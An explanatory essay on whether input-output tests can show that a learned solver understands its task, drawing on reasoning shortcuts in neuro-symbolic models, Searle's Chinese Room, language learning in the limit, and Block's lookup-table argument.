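# Whether behavioural tests can tell a learned algorithmic solver from one that understands the task

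## What does it mean to solve a task without understanding it?

Machine learning systems label images, answer questions and choose actions using procedures inferred from examples rather than written by a programmer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system understands its task, and about whether this can be determined by a behavioural test, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs. In this debate, a solver is any system that maps a task's inputs to answers or actions, whatever goes on inside it. A learned algorithmic solver is one that learned its procedure from observations and need not represent what the task is about.

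### Two solvers that are always right

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a task small enough to check by hand. The solver receives two pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and has to determine whether the sum of the two digits is odd.

One way to do this is to read the digits. Shown a 7 and a 4, a digit solver adds them, gets 11, and answers "odd". A parity solver registers much less. For each picture it records a 1 if the digit is odd and a 0 if it is even, so the 7 and the 4 become 1 and 0, which add up to 1, and the answer is again "odd". The trick works for every pair, because

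(a + b) mod 2 = ((a mod 2) + (b mod 2)) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. If both solvers read handwriting without error, they agree on all 100 ordered pairs of digits, and they are right every time.

The parity solver records only whether each digit is odd or even, so it cannot distinguish a 2 from an 8. Those two bits are enough to answer many other questions, such as whether the product or the difference is odd, or whether the left-hand digit is even, but not to give the sum or say which digit is larger. They help a little with some questions, such as whether the sum is above nine. The digit solver scores 100 on that question. A solver that always says "no" scores 55, because the sum is above nine for 45 of the 100 pairs. The best possible guesses from the two parities score 60, because two odd digits usually add up to more than nine and the other combinations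 usually do not.

A person who wants to know whether 3,871 + 5,542 is odd does well to look only at the last digits, and nobody would take this for a failure to understand addition. The parity solver's way of doing the original task is therefore not necessarily inferior. But the person could also work out the sum on request. The parity solver could not, because it has discarded what it would need, and its answers to the original question don't reveal this.

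A fact about a solver is identifiable, in the statistical sense, when no rival hypothesis under consideration would produce the same evidence. A complete record of odd-or-even answers does not identify whether a solver uses digits or parities, but it does rule out a solver that always answers "odd". Whether a fact is identifiable therefore depends on which rival hypotheses are considered.

Two systems are observationally equivalent when they give the same results on every test considered. The digit solver and the parity solver are observationally equivalent on the original question, but a single request for a sum distinguishes them.

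Performance is the score on a test, while competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure. The parity solver performs perfectly on a test that looks like arithmetic but has very little competence at arithmetic.

The same ambiguity arises during training. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that a model that learns only from the odd-or-even labels has no way to prefer digits over parities, because both fit the labels perfectly. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a model's internal concepts take on unintended meanings that still yield the right answers. Parity is one of a great many such shortcuts here. The problem also extends beyond toy arithmetic. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes the general point that many tasks do not contain enough information for a model to learn the right concepts.

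### The thesis that AI systems need no understanding

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, take the much stronger position that nothing current AI systems do gives a reason to credit them with understanding. They deliberately use a minimal definition of intelligence, the ability to learn from data how to solve a specific task efficiently and accurately. Solving a task in this sense means computing a sequence of steps, an algorithm, and a system can infer that algorithm from data without understanding what the data or the task means.

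They are wary of tests from the outset, observing that a measure of intelligence only quantifies the behaviour an agent shows. Their example is a person of high ability with a severe form of autism who cannot get through an IQ test. This is the reverse of the parity solver's situation, because the person is competent but cannot perform on the test.

Much of the paper surveys AI methods, namely expert systems (programs that search a store of hand-written rules), neural networks, hybrids of the two, and models of cause and effect. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco argue that each runs as a series of computational steps and is therefore an instance of a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. They call this rule-governed handling of signs syntax, and contrast it with semantics, the grasp of what the signs mean. In their view, learning makes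 no fundamental difference, because a rule that a network extracts from statistics is still a rule. They also appeal to "economy of hypothesis" to argue against adding understanding to the explanation, since syntax already accounts for the behaviour.

The argument conflates two claims. The first is that a system *can* solve a task without understanding it, which the parity solver makes easy to accept, at least for small tasks. The second is that existing systems *do* solve their tasks this way, which does not follow from the first. If a sealed box scores perfectly on the parity task, we know that it could contain a parity solver, but not whether it does. The argument has to rely on economy of hypothesis to get from the first claim to the second, and whether that works depends on what "understanding" means.

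Garrido-Merchán and Blanco take understanding to mean grasping a meaning inwardly, as a subject with a point of view. They grant that language models learn representations of what words mean, good enough to do algebra on. But they deny that this is understanding, because no subject inside the machine perceives the meaning.

### The Chinese Room

They say their thesis coincides with the lesson of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle's target in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer "no", and Schank's program could draw the same sort of inference. Some researchers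 held that the program literally understood the stories.

Searle responded by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols to one another purely by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are questions and the ones he returns are answers. With good enough rules, nobody outside could distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

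Those who reply to Searle differ mainly in how much of his argument they accept. The systems reply is that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

A refinement, the virtual mind reply, avoids that answer at least in part. On this view, a running program might create a mind distinct from whoever runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reply at length. In David Cole's version, someone asks the room personal questions in Chinese, such as what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's or reflect his memories, so his own failure to understand Chinese is weak evidence that no understanding is going on.

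Other critics accept that the room as described understands nothing and propose to change it. The robot reply would connect the computer to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to actual hamburgers. This addresses what Stevan Harnad later named the symbol-grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the problem with his comparison to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each symbol leads only to more symbols. Searle objects that the camera's signal would reach the man in the room as more symbols. The brain simulator reply would have the program reproduce every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man operating water pipes and valves in place of the neurons, and finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese.

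The objection to Searle most relevant to behavioural tests is the other minds reply. People judge that others understand by how they behave, so consistency seems to require judging a machine that behaves equally well in the same way. Searle replies that he is asking what one attributes to a person in saying that she understands, not how one knows it. The distinction is fair, but on his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody could tell a person who really understands English from a being that behaves identically but has no conscious experience, and natural selection could not have favoured one over the other.

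*Machines of Meaning* (2024) raises another objection that bears directly on learned solvers. It argues that Searle's story takes the rule book as given, when one cannot judge the whole system without saying where its rules come from. If the rules were an exact simulation of a Chinese speaker, for example, the symbols might get their meaning from that speaker's experience. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco would reject this objection, since they hold that a rule is still a rule wherever it comes from.

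### Three senses of understanding

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that the main replies to Searle's Chinese room argument differ over who or what in the room understands but don't define understanding, so Searle can say that whatever they identify isn't real understanding. That seems right, and much of the disagreement eases once three senses of the word have separate names.

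Strong understanding, in the sense meant by Searle and by Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, is grasping a meaning as a conscious subject does. Neither the digit solver nor the parity solver plausibly has it.

Representational understanding is a weaker requirement. A solver has it when it contains internal states that represent the things the task is about and guide its answers. The digit solver has such states for digits, while the parity solver has them only for oddness and evenness. It is therefore more natural to ask which things a solver represents than whether it understands, since a plain yes or no will often mislead.

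Functional understanding is the ability to answer a wide, specified range of questions about the task, including altered versions of it. The range must be specified because the parity solver does perfectly on some lists of questions and badly on others. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* comes close to this sense when it requires a rule book for multiplication to contain a finite algorithm that works for all inputs, though that requirement also concerns what is inside the book.

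A behavioural test measures functional understanding directly, though a tester can only try a sample of the questions. It gives indirect evidence of representational understanding. If a solver reports the correct sum for every pair of digits, something in it must carry more information than the two parities. Inferring that it has states that stand for digits requires further assumptions, however, because a long enough table of stored answers would produce the same outputs. Whether the test gives any evidence of strong understanding depends on one's philosophy of mind. Someone who holds that mental states just are states with the right causal role can treat good behaviour as evidence of them, but someone who follows Searle cannot once they know that the system runs a program.

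How well the appeal to economy of hypothesis works also depends on which sense of understanding is meant. It has some force against strong understanding, because positing a subject inside the machine would add nothing to the predictions. But the same appeal might also rule out understanding in humans. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that Searle's reasoning would likewise show that brains do not understand, because they work by shifting concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco suspect that explaining human behaviour does require understanding, but they leave the question outside their scope. Without an argument for that suspicion, there is no evident reason to apply the appeal to machines but not to humans.

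Preferring the shortest explanation can also be a reason to attribute representational understanding to a solver. The shortest explanation of why the digit solver can also give the sum, the product and the larger digit is that it has states that represent the digits. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco already accept states that represent the meanings of words.

### What the panda is evidence for

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco offer one piece of experimental evidence. An image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Researchers then apply a perturbation, a controlled change to an input made to see how the output responds. Here the change is a layer of noise, and any human viewer would still plainly see a panda, but the network now labels the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco infer that the network had picked up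 spurious correlations and never understood what a panda is. They add that a similar attack on a stop sign could be dangerous.

They go on to concede that further training can make a network resist such attacks, and they maintain that the resistant network would still not understand, because it would still have no inner experience of what its representations mean. This undercuts the evidence. Let U be the claim that the network understands in the strong sense. Before the test, a reasonable person's confidence in U has to equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely the results are:

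P(U) = P(U | pass) × P(pass) + P(U | fail) × P(fail).

If resisting the attack would not change our confidence that the solver understands the task, then failing to resist it cannot count as evidence against understanding, provided that failure was possible.

The reason they give for discounting a pass, the absence of inner experience, applies to every pass, however the network achieved it. They would need a different reason to discount only the passes that come from special training, as a teacher discounts the marks of a pupil who has seen the exam paper. In the strong sense of understanding, then, their conclusion follows from their definition alone, and the panda adds no support. They anticipate a similar objection, that they have defined understanding so that no machine could achieve it, and reply that they drew the definition from observing how humans understand. They also leave open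 that someone may one day build a machine with a subjective inner life. Neither point gives behavioural tests a role in deciding whether a machine understands in this sense.

Searle gives behaviour slightly more weight. He says it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to a robot whose behaviour matched a human's over a large range, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would no longer do so if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. So for him, passing a behavioural test can count provisionally when we don't know how the system works. This allowance doesn't apply to AI models, because we already know that they run programs.

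The panda is much better evidence about the other two senses. Adding noise to the picture alters the original task, so the gibbon answer counts directly against functional understanding over any range of questions that includes such pictures. It also suggests, less directly, that the states guiding the network's answer track something other than pandas. Resisting the attack is some evidence of understanding in both senses, although resistance gained by training against one kind of noise is little evidence that the network can handle other alterations. The strength of the evidence from passing a test depends on how many solvers with the wrong concepts would also have passed, and for the two handwritten digits one can count them.

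## Can a learner always be right without recovering the rule or its concepts?

The task with two handwritten digits involves a rule (add the numbers and report whether the sum is odd or even) and a set of concepts (the ten digits). A learner can miss either one. It is easier to see how a learner can miss the rule when it has no pictures to interpret and just sees some members of a set of numbers or sentences.

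### Learning a rule from examples that obey it

In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a model of language learning that theorists still use. A language in this model is a set of strings, such as all the sentences that a grammar allows, though the mathematics works equally well for sets of numbers. An adversary picks a target set K from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, … that the learner also knows. It then shows the learner the members of K one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every member must appear eventually. After each example, the learner guesses which set on the list is K. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, and it never sees an example from outside K. The learner identifies K in the limit if every guess from some finite point onwards is correct.

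Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even for the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections allow it. Every set L in the collection needs a finite "tell-tale" subset T, such that no other set in the collection contains T and fits strictly inside L. (The learner also needs a procedure for listing the tell-tales.)

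The condition guards against guesses that are too large. If the learner's guess leaves out part of K, the adversary must eventually show a missing member, which refutes the guess. But if the guess contains all of K and more, no example will ever refute it. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without this risk, because no candidate strictly inside L fits the examples.

Few collections meet the condition. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) note in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that identification fails for essentially every interesting infinite collection of formal languages, and that extra computing power would not help. Replacing the adversary with random sampling does not help either. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if a collection is not identifiable in Gold's model, no learner's error rate is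 guaranteed to shrink to zero when the examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution over the target.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task from naming the set to producing new members of it. The learner succeeds if, from some finite point onwards, everything it produces belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples. They prove that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite sets, meaning one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The regular languages form one such collection, as do the context-free languages.

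### Always right about the next integer

A collection of sets of integers shows how the two demands come apart. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, take as candidates the set Z of all integers and, for every integer i, the set

L(i) = {i, i + 1, i + 2, …},

which starts at i and runs upwards for ever. Suppose the first example is 7. The target might be L(7), L(3), L(−200) or Z, but 8 belongs to all of them. A learner that always names the integer after the largest one it has seen is therefore right from its first answer onwards.

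This learner never finds out whether the set has a lowest member, and no other learner is guaranteed to either. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the following argument for a closely related collection. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued for ever, the target would be L(0), so a successful learner must guess L(0) at some point. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and carries on upwards from where it left off until the learner guesses L(−1). Then it shows −2, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the adversary keeps going upwards and the learner is wrong for ever about a set that does have a lowest member. If the learner makes the expected guess every time, the adversary lists every integer, so the target is Z and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

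Angluin's condition also fails for Z. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member m, and L(m) contains that set but is a proper subset of Z, so Z has no tell-tale.

Even where identification is possible, it can take arbitrarily long. Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can identify the target in the limit by guessing "even length" until an odd-length string appears. But no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, because the adversary can delay the first odd-length string past that number. A learner that only has to produce new strings can stick to even-length ones and never make a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every finite collection of candidates, some fixed number of distinct examples is enough for generation.

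### Why generation is always possible

A learner cannot always succeed by picking the first set on the list that fits all the examples so far and producing members of it. This strategy fails for the same reason that identification fails. If Z comes first on the list, the learner stays with Z forever and may produce −5 when the target is L(0).

Kleinberg and Mullainathan get around this with what they call critical languages. A set on the list is consistent if it contains every example so far. A consistent set is critical if it is a subset of every consistent set earlier on the list. At step t, the learner finds the last critical set among the first t sets on the list and produces that set's first member that has not yet appeared.

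To see why this works, say that K is number z on the list. Some of the z − 1 earlier sets may lack a member of K. The adversary has to show each of those missing members eventually, and when it does, the corresponding set stops being consistent. Only finitely many sets come before K, so after a finite time every earlier set that is still consistent contains all of K. From then on K is critical. Critical sets are also nested, since by definition each is a subset of the critical ones before it. Once t has reached z, then, the last critical set is either K or a subset of K, and in both cases the learner's output is valid. (Checking whether one infinite set lies inside another may be impossible for a computer. The full algorithm compares longer and longer finite portions instead.)

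The learner never finds out which of the critical sets is K. With the integers, if the target has a lowest member, the procedure reaches the target but gets no sign that it has. If the target is Z, the procedure's working hypothesis can keep changing forever while its answers remain valid.

The theorem also holds if the adversary adds a finite set V of wrong strings to the examples. For every candidate L and every finite set F of strings, we can add L ∪ F to the list. The longer list is still countable and includes K ∪ V, so the algorithm eventually produces only unseen members of K ∪ V. Once every string in V has appeared, all the unseen members belong to K.

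Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss a collection of this kind, in which each candidate is an arithmetic progression together with an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers. No new number is ever a safe answer, because some candidate that fits the examples excludes it. But a learner can take the two largest numbers so far, i < j, and answer j + (j − i). Once i and j are both larger than every extra number, this answer is always in the progression. The learner therefore makes only finitely many mistakes, though it cannot tell when it has made the last one.

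### How much coverage brings the rule back

A learner can produce only valid strings and still cover very little of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm may at first produce strings from a set that is too large, and may later draw on a smaller and smaller part of the target. They compare the early phase to hallucination in language models and the later one to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off between validity and breadth.

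For the most part, no learner can produce only valid output and also cover the unseen members of K. The follow-up work calls this coverage breadth, and lets the learner output a whole set at a time. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that valid output with full breadth is possible only for collections that are identifiable in Gold's sense. Its proof covers a large class of generators, including any that produce text one token at a time, as language models do. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* extends the result to all generators.

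Full breadth is so demanding because a generator that had it would supply evidence about what lies outside the set, and Gold's learner has no such evidence. If a string has not appeared among the examples and the generator cannot produce it, the string is not in K. If we can check what the generator can produce, we can use this to reject a guess that is too large.

In the second of these papers, Kalavasis and colleagues prove a more general result: if a generator can have a property with respect to only one set in the collection at a time, then achieving that property requires identifying the target set. Full breadth without error is such a property, but producing valid new members is not, because a learner that names the next larger integer does this for Z and for infinitely many other targets at once.

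Relaxing the requirement slightly helps in some cases. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each i, the same set with i removed. Identification fails because no finite tell-tale can rule out a larger missing integer. But at step n a generator can output every unseen integer above n. Once n reaches the missing integer, if there is one, the output is valid and omits only finitely many members of the target. The literature calls this approximate breadth. The generator still cannot determine whether an integer is missing.

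In general, approximate breadth requires a weaker version of Angluin's condition. Each set L needs a finite subset T such that any candidate that contains T and fits strictly inside L lacks only finitely many members of L. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found the same condition for a related task, in which the learner must eventually be able to list the rest of the language without seeing more examples. The condition is still hard to meet. The sets L(i) and Z fail it, because Z has infinitely many members below any starting point, and Kalavasis and colleagues report that the regular languages fail it too. They also prove that the advantage disappears if the generator must eventually stop changing its set of possible outputs. The generator in the example above never stops changing it, because its cut-off n keeps moving. Later papers relax the coverage requirement further, for instance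 by measuring how densely the output fills the target.

Negative examples help much more. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the learner also sees strings labelled as outside the target, valid generation with full breadth becomes possible for every countable collection. A guess that is too large will eventually be ruled out, because some string it wrongly includes will appear with that label. They suggest that the feedback language models receive after their initial training may be important for this reason.

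Asking a solver for one more valid answer is therefore a poor test of whether it has the rule, no matter how many times the tester asks. The tester can learn more from the range of what the solver will and will not produce.

### From valid sentences to meanings

These theorems treat a language only as a set of strings, so a learner could satisfy them without associating any string with a meaning. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked when text alone is enough to recover relations between meanings. Their learner has access to assertions, such as a line in a computer program stating that two expressions are equal. The aim is to emulate the meanings, which means building representations that preserve relations such as "these two expressions have the same value".

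They found that assertions are enough if the language is transparent in a strong sense, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "3 + 4" does in ordinary arithmetic. If an expression's value can change with context, as the value of a variable x does in a program, emulation can be uncomputable, so no algorithm could do it in general.

Even successful emulation does not solve the symbol-grounding problem, because a learner could correctly group all expressions of equal value without connecting the group that contains "3 + 4" to seven objects on a table. A very similar problem arises when a network has to learn concepts from labels.

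### Counting the ways to read two digits

Suppose the designer supplies the rule, and the solver has to learn only the concepts. This is a common arrangement in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. A network takes the two pictures and outputs a digit for each. A fixed layer then adds the digits and outputs "odd" or "even". Training uses only the correct final label, not the correct digits.

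*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* defines reasoning shortcuts formally for this arrangement. Write g for the true concepts in an input, such as the pair (7, 4), α(g) for the concepts that the network reports when the truth is g, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. The intended α leaves every g unchanged. A reasoning shortcut is any other α that the network is able to learn and that satisfies

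β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training.

The full definition also allows α to spread probability over several readings, but only the shortcuts that use a single reading can be counted. Their number is the number of maps α that satisfy the equation, minus one for the intended map.

The figures that follow for handwritten digits are a fresh calculation from this definition, not published results. Assume that the network reads each picture separately, that the same digit-reader serves both pictures, and that all 100 ordered pairs of digits occur in training. The reader then amounts to a map r from the ten digits to the ten digits, and there are 10¹⁰ such maps. The labels are all correct if, for every pair a and b,

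r(a) + r(b) has the same parity as a + b.

Either r keeps the parity of every digit or it flips the parity of every digit. If it kept the parity of a and flipped that of b, the pair (a, b) would get the wrong label. When r keeps parities, it can send each digit to any of five values, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 maps. Flipping them gives the same number again. In total,

2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250

maps produce perfect labels, and one of them is the intended map.

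A map that flips every digit's parity still gives correct answers. One such map swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. Shown a 7 and a 4, the network labels them 6 and 5. These add up to 11, as the true digits do, so the answer "odd" is correct. For other pairs the sum may differ from the true one, but its parity is always right because the two flips cancel.

With single bits instead of digits, the same reasoning gives two maps, the intended one and one that swaps 0 and 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* also counts two maps for this task, which it calls XOR.

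The shared reader already greatly reduces the number of perfect maps. A network that processed both pictures together could map any pair to any other pair whose sum has the same parity. There are 50 pairs with even sums and 50 with odd sums, so there would be 50⁵⁰ × 50⁵⁰ perfect maps, or about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹.

### Which labels pin down the concepts

If the label is the sum itself and both pictures still share one reader, only the intended reading fits the labels. Pairs of equal digits are enough to show this. When both pictures show the digit a, the label is 2a, so 2r(a) = 2a and r(a) = a. Under the odd-or-even rule, such a pair is always labelled "even", so it gives no information about the reader.

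*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports a general theorem by Wang and colleagues. Suppose one reader handles k separate inputs and, when all k share the same concept, the rule gives a different label for each possible concept. Then a small error rate on labels guarantees a small error rate on concepts. The bound on the concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the label error, so the guarantee weakens as k grows. With two digits, cutting the label error by a factor of 100 lowers the bound only by a factor of 10. If the rule doesn't meet the condition, a reader can get every label right and every concept wrong, as the swapping reader does.

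The guarantee also depends on which combinations appear in training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example with two training items: pictures of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and pictures of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A learner could fit both sums while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding two more items, 5 and 5 with the sum 10 and 5 and 3 with the sum 8, rules out every wrong reading of these four digits. The first added item fixes the reading of 5, and the other digits then follow from the remaining sums.

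Asking for several labels at once also narrows the possible readings. The table shows how many readings of the four digits fit the two original items. These counts are also new calculations.

| Labels given for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

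For these two items, the sum and the product together still allow shortcuts, although *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that they leave only the intended reading. A reader that takes 4 for 5 and 5 for 4 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. Swapping 3 and 2 also leaves both results unchanged. The comparison does depend on the order, so adding it removes the last three shortcuts. The paper's error is small, but it shows how easy it is to miss a symmetry in the rules, even when looking for one. Adding tasks generally leaves less room for shortcuts, and a solver with enough different goals may have to encode a good deal about its world.

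The most direct remedy is concept supervision, in which people label the concepts as well as the final answers. This takes a lot of labelling. In the worst case it requires examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible enough network could fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify the concepts in the others. A variant that needs less labelling gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes.

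Some remedies need no concept labels, but they remove only certain shortcuts. One is to make the network rebuild the original picture from the concept it reported, which it cannot do well if it reports the same value for a 2 and an 8. In the odd-or-even task, requiring ten distinct values would cut the 19,531,250 readings to the 28,800 that only shuffle the names of the digits. Reconstruction cannot reduce the number further, because a network that consistently calls a 2 "8" and an 8 "2" can still redraw both.

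Bortolotti and colleagues prove that any model that fits the labels perfectly on unlimited data has found the intended concepts, provided that no shortcuts that commit to one reading remain and three other conditions hold. The picture must determine its concepts, the concepts must determine the label, and the rule layer must not reward hedging. This last condition means that a blend of two concept readings with different labels must produce a less confident answer than the better of the two readings would alone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* notes that the common methods based on probabilistic logic satisfy this last condition.

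### Pedestrians and red lights

The same ambiguity appears in a driving task based on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashboard camera images. In a simplified version, a network detects pedestrians and traffic lights, and a fixed rule requires the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The label for each image indicates only whether the car should stop.

"Pedestrian" and "red light" play the same part in this rule. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian makes the car stop whenever it should. More images do not help, even if they cover every combination of pedestrians and lights, because this network gives the correct label for all of them.

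The car may go only when a scene has neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so the network has to read that kind of scene correctly. It can read each of the other three kinds (pedestrian only, red light only, both) as any of the three and still label every scene correctly, which gives 3³ = 27 possible readings. One of them reports a red light whenever a pedestrian or a red light is present, and never reports a pedestrian.

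The confusion becomes visible when the rule changes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a hypothetical case in which the network is moved to an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, where the same confusion about concepts would lead to dangerous actions.

Adding a constraint to the rule can sometimes break the symmetry. If the designer specifies that a red light and a green light are never on together, a network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a red light will violate the constraint when a pedestrian stands in front of a green light, because it will output both red and green. This works only if such scenes occur in the training data and someone thinks of the constraint. It is also not possible for every task, since adding a constraint to the addition of digits would change what addition means.

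*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* compares ten remedies for shortcuts across several benchmarks. Researchers had tried four of them on the driving task, BDD-OIA, and none prevented every shortcut. The four included concept supervision and prototypes, which had both prevented every shortcut on simpler tasks with digits and geometric shapes.

A model can still flag the shortcuts that remain. A method called bears trains several concept-readers to differ from one another while all still predict the correct labels. If one classifies a figure as a pedestrian and another classifies it as a red light, the labels do not determine that concept. A concept they all agree on, such as "green light", is probably safe to rely on, although agreement does not prove that it is correct. Five to ten concept-readers were enough in the published experiments.

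### When the solver has to learn the rule as well

So far the designer has supplied the rule. If the solver has to learn both the rule and the concepts, errors in the two can combine, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calls a joint reasoning shortcut. Its example again uses odd and even sums. The training data include pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but none with an even digit followed by an odd one.

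Suppose the solver records 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd digit, as the parity solver does, and then learns to subtract the second number from the first. It gets 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1, all correct. On the kind of pair missing from training, an even digit followed by an odd one, it gets 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a possible answer. The solver gets every training example right even though it has misread the digits and learned subtraction instead of addition.

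Solvers that learn their own rules can have far more shortcuts than solvers with a fixed rule, and the remedies for shortcuts work less well when the rule is learned. Labelling the concepts can teach a solver to read the digits accurately, but it may still learn the wrong rule.

### Possible shortcuts and actual ones

The number of shortcuts doesn't give the odds that a trained network will learn the intended reading. Although 19,531,250 readings fit the labels equally well, training does not pick one at random. The network's design and the way it learns favour some readings over others, and the count doesn't show which. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that networks may learn the intended concepts even where shortcuts are available. It also cites many experiments in which networks trained in the standard way learned shortcuts, but acknowledges that the frequency of shortcuts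 in real applications is hard to gauge. Finding out which reading a given network has learned requires examining that network.

The generation theorem also shows what some learner can do, not what existing language models do. A model that has produced only valid strings may already have identified the correct set. The theorem shows only that its valid output doesn't prove that it has.

A shortcut also need not mean a lack of understanding, at least in the representational sense. The 19,531,250 readings of the digits differ widely. Only 50 of them use just two values, one for all the even digits and one for all the odd digits, and a solver with one of these readings keeps no more information than the parity solver does. The 28,800 readings that shuffle the digits lose no information, because a solver with one of them has a separate state for each of the ten digits. A translation table would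 be enough to correct it. The formal definition counts it as a shortcut because the fixed rule uses the digits' names, and a swapped name makes the sum come out wrong. But it seems strained to say that such a solver has no concept of a 2 when it responds to every 2 in the same distinctive way. The theorems do not address strong understanding.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large AI models. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* predicts that training on huge collections of images and captions will act partly as concept supervision and partly as training on many tasks at once, both of which reduce shortcuts. For example, it is difficult to match millions of captions to pictures without separating colours from shapes. But the paper also cites recent findings that models that handle both images and text still fail to recognise some basic visual concepts. Whether these models take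 reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question, partly because current theory assumes a separate layer for the rule, which most of them lack.

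## Could enough tests settle the matter in principle?

Unlike a learner in Gold's game, who has to take whatever examples the adversary shows, a tester can choose her own questions, ask as many as she likes and base each one on the answers so far. The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that this is still not enough, though Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956.

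### A table of every conversation

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) turned this into the most defensible behavioural definition of intelligence he could construct: the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Defining intelligence as a capacity avoids some easy counterexamples, because a paralysed person, or a clever one who feigns stupidity, still has the capacity without showing it. Block also granted, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" could be defined without relying on a judge's impressions.

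He then described a machine that meets the definition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the tester types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the tester replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine can handle anything the tester might type, but all the wit in its replies comes from the programmers, and Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

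If Block is right about the machine, the definition is false. One system could be intelligent and another not, even if they matched in everything they do and would do, so intelligence depends at least partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Block's argument excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour, and he doesn't conclude that an intelligent system has to work as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose psychology turns out to work on quite different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

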